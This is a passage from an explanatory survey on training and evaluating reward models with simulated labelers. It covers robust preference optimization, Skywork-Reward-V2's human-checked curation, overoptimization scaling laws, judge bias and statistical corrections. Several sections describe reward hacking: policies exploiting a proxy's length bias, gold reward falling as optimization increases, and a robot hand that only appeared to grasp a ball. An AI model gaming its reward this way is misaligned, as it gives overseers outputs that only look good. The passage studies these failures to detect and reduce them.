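A developer who can't tell which reward model is right can train a policy that does acceptably well under all of them. Suppose a policy that pads its answers gains 2 points from a reward model that rewards length and loses 0.5 from one that doesn't, while a policy that corrects its facts gains 1 point from both. Judging each policy by its worse result favors correcting facts, at 1 point, over padding, at −0.5.

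*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on relabeled data. The researchers trained an oracle on the human preferences in the Reddit summarization dataset TL;DR, then used it to relabel every pair and later to judge the policies. From the relabeled pairs they selected training sets of 30,000 in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. For each set, they trained five reward models on subsets with different shares of wins for longer summaries, so that the models would favor length to different degrees.

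Each of the five reward models measures the policy's improvement over the starting model. The policy is trained to maximize the smallest of these improvements, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In practice, each training step moves the policy's implied score gaps toward those of the reward model they already match best. An extra penalty keeps the policy likely to produce the kinds of response the starting model produces.

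The worst-case method generally did best when the longer summary won at most half of the training pairs. This setting was difficult because the oracle, unlike the training data, favored longer summaries. The policy often followed a reward model whose length bias was the opposite of the training data's. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the pairs, learning from a single reward model worked better. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the researchers added no bias, the worst-case policy beat the DPO policy in 49.7% of comparisons and lost in 46.9%.

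The method depends on having a good scorer in the set. If all five models reward the same mistake, the worst case rewards it too. If the set is too varied, at least one model will give almost any change a low score, and the policy will stay close to where it started. Fisch and colleagues also tried a set made from different stages of training a single reward model, but it brought no benefit. Their successful set varied in length bias because they knew which bias to vary, whereas developers using an oracle with an unknown bias would have to guess which one to vary.

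The oracle supplied the labels and the final scores, so the test also rewards agreement with it. The test shows that the method can resist a biased selection of training pairs, but not that it can resist bias in the oracle.

### How Skywork-Reward-V2 checked its labels

All of these methods are limited when every scorer learned from the same labels. The curation of Skywork-Reward-V2 brought in new human judgments and used them to check a much larger collection. It had two stages, the first with fewer than a million pairs and the second with tens of millions. In each of eight rounds of the first stage, Liu and colleagues did the following:

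1. Human annotators verified a set of pairs, called the gold data. Language models labeled another set, called the silver data.
2. The team trained a reward model on the silver data and tested it on the gold data.
3. For each gold pair, they searched the unchecked pool for similar pairs, up to eight if the reward model got the gold pair wrong and fewer if it was confidently right.
4. Several language models labeled these new pairs by vote, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples.

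The third step can find a pattern in the reward model's errors, such as failures on strict formatting instructions, and collect more pairs of the same kind. But the search starts from gold pairs, so it can't find weaknesses that don't show up in those pairs.

Before the annotators judged a pair, a language model described the task, how objective the choice was and what a good answer would need. They had to check facts with a search engine and could consult language models, but had to make the final judgment themselves. Each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 people produced about 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months.

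In the second stage, the team trained a separate gold reward model on all the human-verified pairs. One check compared each existing label with the preference of the best first-stage reward model, and the language models relabeled the pair if the two disagreed. Another check kept a pair if its label matched the gold model and either the best first-stage model or the language models. About 5 million pairs passed this second check without new annotation.

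This is still agreement filtering, but the scorers were trained on different labels, one of them only on labels that people had checked. In a sample, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the gold model and the best first-stage model kept, and with 92% of those they reversed. The first-stage model alone reached only 78% and 79%, and the gold model alone did slightly worse than the two together. The two weren't fully independent, because human-verified examples had guided the silver labels, but combining them helped, unlike combining the two older Skywork models.

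### Which part of the checking mattered

The team tested the parts of the pipeline separately, using only the first round. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the language models similar human-labeled examples added 0.9 points compared with using them without examples.

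A second experiment compared ways of using human annotators:

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | |
| Only the conversation and two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a language model's description of the task and criteria | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The annotators worked on a different set of pairs in each condition, and the sets could differ by up to 0.6 points in quality, so the 0.4-point gain is too small to show that quick human judgments helped. Most of the benefit came from giving people criteria and the means to check facts. Calling a label "human-verified" is therefore useful only if the report also says how the person verified it.

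The gap grew over the eight rounds. Models trained on the unchecked labels ended at 72.2. Filtering with a reward model and language models, but no human guidance, reached 74.2. Human-guided filtering reached 79.0, and 83.0 when the team also reversed the labels that failed the check and put those pairs back. Without human guidance, reversing labels added only 0.3 points.

Reversal needs a more accurate check than filtering does. A developer who wrongly discards a good pair loses one example, but one who wrongly reverses it adds a false example to the dataset. By the earlier formula, random errors at rate ε multiply a weak preference by 1 − 2ε. Reversed labels that are right 60% of the time, as with the older Skywork models, therefore keep only 0.2 of the signal, compared with 0.84 for labels that are right 92% of the time.

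The same benefit appeared in the final models at full scale. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 26 million curated pairs averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks. Adding pairs from the 14 million discarded ones, with their labels reversed, raised the average to 88.6. The team did not check the reversed pairs any further and warns that they may contain noise or judgments that the benchmarks don't cover.

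Better scorers also produced better policies. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 33.2 on four instruction-following tests before reinforcement learning. Training against the 2024 oracle raised this to 34.4, and against the new 8-billion-parameter model to 40.9. An older 8-billion-parameter Skywork model lowered it to 31.6, so its errors did more harm than its correct scores did good. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, all three scorers helped, and the newest helped most.

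The weak results for language models without human guidance may be out of date. An ensemble of all the language models used for annotation, including stronger ones added late in the project, averaged 86.0 on the same benchmarks, slightly above the reward model trained on the curated pairs. The team could not afford to run the strongest models on the whole collection.

The evidence is also weaker for matters of taste. The annotators prioritized objective pairs with little controversy and discarded those they couldn't decide. They also followed set criteria for each pair instead of their own preferences. This made the labels more consistent but, as the team acknowledges, may leave out minority views.

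## What experiments with a simulated labeler can show

Most researchers can't afford human checks like those behind Skywork-Reward-V2, so many experiments use an oracle instead of annotators. These experiments can settle some questions but not others.

With an oracle as the labeler, researchers can directly measure whether a student learns more from 10,000 five-level labels or from 20,000 hard ones, because they can compute the oracle's score for any response, including ones that no student has seen. The result applies to learning from that oracle. Whether the same format would work better for human feedback also depends on how people's judgments differ from the oracle's, which researchers can't learn from oracle labels alone, however many they collect.

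### Gold reward that rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues introduced the gold reward model in 2022 to study overoptimization, in which a policy's responses get worse while their scores on an imperfect reward model keep rising. A gold model can score responses at every stage of training at almost no cost, whereas people would have to make new judgments each time.

Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train students of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which they call proxies. They then used two methods to search for responses that a proxy scores highly. In best-of-n sampling, a policy writes n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself to raise the proxy's score. The gold model scored the responses from both methods.

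The amount of optimization is measurable as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the new distribution of responses matches the original and grows as they separate. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold reward gained over the starting policy closely followed two formulas:

gain with best-of-n = d · (α − β · d)

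gain with reinforcement learning = d · (α − β · log d)

α controls the early rise and β controls the later fall, and their values differ between methods. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls to zero at d = 5. Halving β moves the peak to d = 5 and doubles its height. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

Larger proxies had a smaller β for both methods, so they tolerated more optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

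Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If a proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking responses with higher proxy scores would still raise the gold score on average. If the gold score and the noise had equal variances, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data. They calculate that splitting the optimization into k rounds, and training a proxy on fresh labels for each, would add β · d · log k to the final gain, but they did not test this.

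These results describe the gap between a proxy and its gold model. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their setup leaves out is the gap between the labels and what people want. A human labeler may pick a response that only appears to meet the request. In a well-known case, a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned a behavior that only appeared to be grasping a ball.

They also warn that reward models may be substantially correlated. Their gold model and proxies all came from the GPT-3 family, so they probably share some errors, which the gold score can't reveal. With human judges, the decline could therefore begin earlier or be larger. The policies in the study were also too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. The researchers expected that the formulas might fail for policies that can, and this caveat has become more pressing since 2022.

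*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defends the setup with the usual argument that a small model imitating a large gold model resembles a large model imitating humans. The analogy reproduces the difference in size, but a small language model has much more in common with a large one than either has with a person.

### How the number of labels limits the gain

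Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but no formula for its effect was as clean as the ones above. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of labeled comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K}).

The reasoning treats optimization as picking the best of many random draws. Suppose the gold scores of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that stays within divergence K of its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K), however much it knows about the scores. The data impose their own limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and if a share p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt, about 2pM of them are usable. The best of that many draws is limited too, which gives

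gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of pairs achieves a gain of this order. Their construction compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which produces a complete ranking.

The data limit grows very slowly under this law. With p = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 24%. The law also suggests that K, the distance a policy is allowed to drift, should grow in step with log(pM), because a smaller K wastes information in the labels and a larger one risks overoptimization.

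Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They collected 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and paired them to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold reward it reached.

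For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak. A curve in √M explained 80.3% and a straight line in M explained 57.1%, so the data clearly rule out growth that fast. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, too close to √(log M) to tell the two apart with ten models per fit. For the two larger proxies trained on exact labels, statistical tests favored √(log M) over log M.

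The researchers also drew labels at random from the gold model's probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them. The fit was looser, at 94.7% to 96.3%, and log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. This is good evidence that the slow growth persists with random errors, but the test included no systematic errors.

Several features of the setup limit what the result shows. The researchers found each proxy's peak by consulting the gold model, which would be expensive for a developer working with people. They increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 pairs each, so the experiment doesn't separate the value of more prompts from the value of more pairs per prompt. One Qwen model wrote every response, and the proxies only selected or reweighted them, so the experiment leaves out the unfamiliar text that a policy produces as it changes during training. The gold scores also only approximated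 the normal distribution that the theory assumes, since they were skewed toward low values on all four prompts that the researchers examined.

The law describes how fast a student approaches its oracle's preferences, including its biases. Aouad and colleagues leave testing the law on human preferences to future work.

### From agreement with the oracle to agreement with people

Suppose a student agrees with its oracle on 94% of pairs, about the rate on held-out pairs in the 2024 relabeling study, and the oracle picks the response that people prefer on 70%. If the student departs from the oracle equally often whether the oracle is right or wrong, the earlier formula for the student's accuracy gives

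0.94 × 0.70 + 0.06 × 0.30 = 67.6%.

Without that assumption, the result depends on where the 6% of disagreements fall:

| Where the student disagrees with the oracle | Student's agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Only where the oracle is right | 64% |
| Equally often in both cases | 67.6% |
| Only where the oracle is wrong | 76% |

Every row shows 94% agreement with the oracle. A second student that agrees with the oracle on 90% of pairs could be right on anywhere from 60% to 80% of them, so its lower score doesn't prove that it is worse.

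The 70% is realistic. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's choices with 39,716 human votes from Arena, leaving out ties, and found that they matched 68.34% of the time. As with PPE Preference, part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among people.

A student that improves on its oracle can receive a lower grade as a result. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this for yes-or-no questions in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Suppose a judge answers 80% of the questions correctly. Two models get all of those right, and one also gets another 5% of the questions right while the better one gets another 10%. Graded against the judge's answers, the first model scores 95% and the better one 90%, because every correction of the judge counts as a mistake.

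Methods can also gain by exploiting an oracle's bias. Suppose two methods each produce a policy, and the policies answer the same 100 prompts. The first policy's answer is more accurate on 60 prompts and the second's on the other 40, but the second's answer is always longer. As in the earlier example of length bias, people choose the more accurate answer 90% of the time, and the oracle makes mistakes only when that answer is shorter, on 40% of those prompts.

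| Judge | Wins for the more accurate policy | Wins for the longer-winded policy |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 36 | 64 |
| People | 58 | 42 |

The oracle picks the more accurate answer on 76 of the 100 prompts, which sounds respectable, yet it reverses the result.

Evaluation is circular when the same model both shapes a system and grades it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) demonstrates this with search systems. The researchers used UMBRELA, a language-model judge of relevance, to reorder the results of existing systems, then graded the new rankings with both UMBRELA and human labels. The reordering improved the systems by human standards, but UMBRELA's grades were inflated. The same systems scored only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The two sets of grades also ranked the top systems differently.

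*CogEvol* (2026), which trains models to generate learning environments, compared the reward it uses for both training and benchmarking with human ratings of 128 pages. The reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings averaged 0.25 on the same scale. The reward's scores therefore can't replace human ratings, but the averages alone don't show that the benchmark ranks models incorrectly, since a constant offset would leave the ranking unchanged.

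The relabeling study's double use of RewardBench is a milder case, because the benchmark's labels didn't come from the oracle. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* is a closer one. Its gold judge, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, was trained on Reddit votes on stories and matched those votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers used it to relabel other story pairs, then trained smaller judges on the results, some that answered immediately and others that reasoned first.

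The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. But when policies were trained with the small judges, the gold judge's peak rating was higher for the policy trained with the immediate judge in seven of eight settings. The researchers had a different model, Qwen3-235B, compare outputs from two of those settings. It preferred the policies trained with immediate judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is compatible with no advantage. The gold judge also answers immediately and comes from the same model family, so its ratings may partly reward similarity to itself. The researchers raise this possibility but did not test it.

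### Simulated labelers checked against people

The most direct check on a simulated labeler is to run the same experiment twice, once with simulated labels and judges and once with human ones. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) did this for several ways of training a policy. It used 13 simulated annotators built from prompted language models, and reversed 25% of the training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. Without this noise, the simulated judges matched the majority vote of three people on 65% of pairs, about as often as another person did (66%).

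Across 11 systems, the simulated and human experiments produced almost the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 means an identical order). The correlation was 0.94 without existing models such as GPT-4, for which the two experiments differed only in their judges. The agreement is also partly due to large gaps between systems, since human win rates ranged from 6.5% for an untrained LLaMA model to 69.8% for GPT-4.

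The simulated judges' ranking was less reliable for systems with similar scores. They ranked a model trained on 52,000 demonstrations above one trained on 10,000, by 39.2% to 36.7%, but people preferred the model trained on 10,000, by 44.3% to 40.7%. Many papers on reward models report differences of this size.

Dubois and colleagues also tested whether overoptimization occurs with human labels. Policies trained on these labels improved and then got worse according to human judges, as expected from the gold-model experiments. The noisy pool of simulated annotators reproduced this pattern. A single GPT-4 annotator did not, although it matched human choices more closely than the noisy pool. When GPT-4 supplied both the labels and the judgments, picking the best of 1,024 responses looked much better than reinforcement learning, but people preferred the policy from reinforcement learning.

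The researchers suspect that GPT-4's consistency was the cause, because inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model. But inconsistency can't be the whole explanation, because overoptimization still occurred when Gao and colleagues used labels from a gold model that always favored the higher-scoring response. The comparison shows that agreement on individual pairs is a poor predictor of whether a simulated labeler will reproduce the course of an experiment.

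The best simulator for research was also the worst teacher. Dubois and colleagues trained policies with reinforcement learning on three kinds of label and had people compare the responses with those of an older OpenAI model:

| Labels used in training | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| Noisy simulated annotators | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 annotator | 50% |
| People | 55% |

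A simulated labeler that imitates human inconsistency is useful for choosing between methods, but a consistent one is better for training a model to release. Researchers who validate a labeler for one purpose therefore need to validate it separately for the other.

*AlpacaFarm* provides limited evidence about today's experiments. Every policy started from a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, the instructions were simple, and the human labels came from a small group of crowdworkers chosen partly because they agreed with the researchers. The simulated annotators were prompted language models, which may make different errors from a trained reward model.

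Human checks can also show that a system has got worse. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) studied image generators that learn from their own scores. Three annotators compared images for 100 prompts without knowing which model had made them, and their ratings confirmed that the self-trained generator followed its prompts less faithfully. The annotators passed 87 of 90 hidden attention checks, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the result.

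### Correcting oracle results with a few human votes

Researchers don't have to choose between many biased labels and a few expensive ones. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, combines them. In the comparison of the accurate and long-winded policies, suppose people vote on 400 randomly chosen prompts and prefer the long-winded policy on 43%. The oracle prefers it on 65% of the same prompts and on 64% of 10,000 others. The corrected estimate is

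H + λ · (O_other − O_same),

where H is the human win rate, O_same is the oracle's win rate on the prompts that people judged, and O_other is its win rate on the rest. The number λ determines how much weight the oracle gets. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 43 + 0.5 × (64 − 65) = 42.5%.

The human votes set the level of this estimate. The oracle only adjusts for luck in the choice of prompts, which here favored the long-winded policy slightly more than usual. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average, even if the oracle is badly biased.

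The oracle's contribution depends on its correlation with the human votes. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that with plenty of automatic scores and the best λ, the share of human labels saved is about the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences, so a correlation of 0.6 saves about 36%. A negative correlation also helps, because λ can be negative. They developed their version for comparing translation systems and validated it on six datasets.

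In the two-policy example, the squared correlation is about 0.24 if the oracle's mistakes are unrelated to people's minority votes. Adding 10,000 oracle labels to the 400 votes then makes the estimate about as precise as one from 520 votes alone. This is a modest gain from so many labels, though they cost very little.

The return is even smaller at realistic levels of agreement. If two policies are evenly matched and the oracle agrees with people on a share a of pairs, favoring neither policy, the correlation between its votes and theirs is 2a − 1. An oracle with GPT-5.2's 68.34% agreement would save about 13% of the human votes. Saving half would take about 85% agreement.

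Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many judgments it supplies. The proof assumes yes-or-no scores and randomly chosen examples.

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge has a small bias or saves many human labels. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of tasks and a judge assesses 90% of its answers correctly. At best, the judge catches every failure, which is 10% of the answers, and wrongly rejects another 10%. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, and it saves 44% of the human labels. A judge that accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time but saves no labels.

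In experiments with real judges, the saving also stayed below half in almost every case, both on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for expert judges. The exceptions came when strong judges graded much weaker models. Graded judgments helped somewhat more than yes-or-no ones. The limit also doesn't apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, so oracles may save more on such tasks.

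Another correction uses the judge's two error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from examples that both people and the judge have graded. If q₁ is the share of truly good answers that the judge accepts and q₀ is the share of bad ones it rejects, then

true success rate = (judge's success rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The judge's error rates have to apply to the model being evaluated, because a judge that overrates length will accept more bad answers from a long-winded model than from a terse one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for several models without evidence that they apply to each. When two models are close in quality, even a small remaining bias can make the worse one appear better.

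Prediction-powered inference usually also requires that earlier votes not affect which pairs humans judge. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings where pairs are chosen based on earlier votes, so that evaluators can collect more votes on the models that are hardest to tell apart.

Removing a suspected bias without human labels is riskier. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) corrected judges' rankings for length, which helped where length had no bearing on quality. But on SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings, longer summaries were better, and the correction reduced the share of top summaries that the judge identified from 0.52 to 0.43. Only human judgments could have shown whether length was related to quality in each case.

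### What a paper should report

A paper that uses simulated labels should first state where every label came from, including the labels that trained the oracle. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) is a good example. It discloses that human experts scored only 15 of its 54 test items and that a model calibrated on their scores labeled the other 39, so readers can see that most of its accuracy figures measure agreement with a model. For graded labels, the paper should also give the temperature and how the researchers chose it.

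The oracle's agreement with people on a public benchmark may not carry over to the experiment's data, so researchers should measure it on the pairs they relabeled and again on responses from the finished policy, where the oracle is more likely to fail. They should also report how often people agree with one another. Such a check is affordable; Dubois and colleagues paid $242 for human judgments of one model's responses to 805 instructions.

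Agreement rates measured on small samples are very uncertain. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), the judge matched one author's blind labels on 80% of pairs, but with only 48 pairs, the true rate could easily be 11 points higher or lower. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends reporting the size of the calibration set, the judge's two error rates, whether the results are raw or corrected, and which sources of random error the confidence intervals cover.

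The final judge should be independent of the oracle. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) treats the rise in its training score as uninformative, because training would raise that score whether or not the answers improved. Two judges from other model families therefore regraded the answers. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* also used an outside judge, on 12 tasks, and found a gain of 0.129, compared with 0.069 under the original judges. However, models from different developers can still share training data, as many on the RewardBench leaderboard did.

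A second judge can test whether the trained policies are better, but not whether the experiment would have come out the same with other labels. To test that, researchers need to relabel the data with a second oracle, retrain the policies and see whether the same method wins. If a different method wins, the original result depended partly on the first oracle. A repeat win is evidence that the result doesn't depend on the choice of oracle, and that evidence is stronger when the two oracles' training labels have less in common.

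In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) graded fixed sets of responses with different model judges and found that changing the judge could by itself change the scores. Newer versions of a judge were not reliably better, and asking the same judge several times added little when its errors were correlated.
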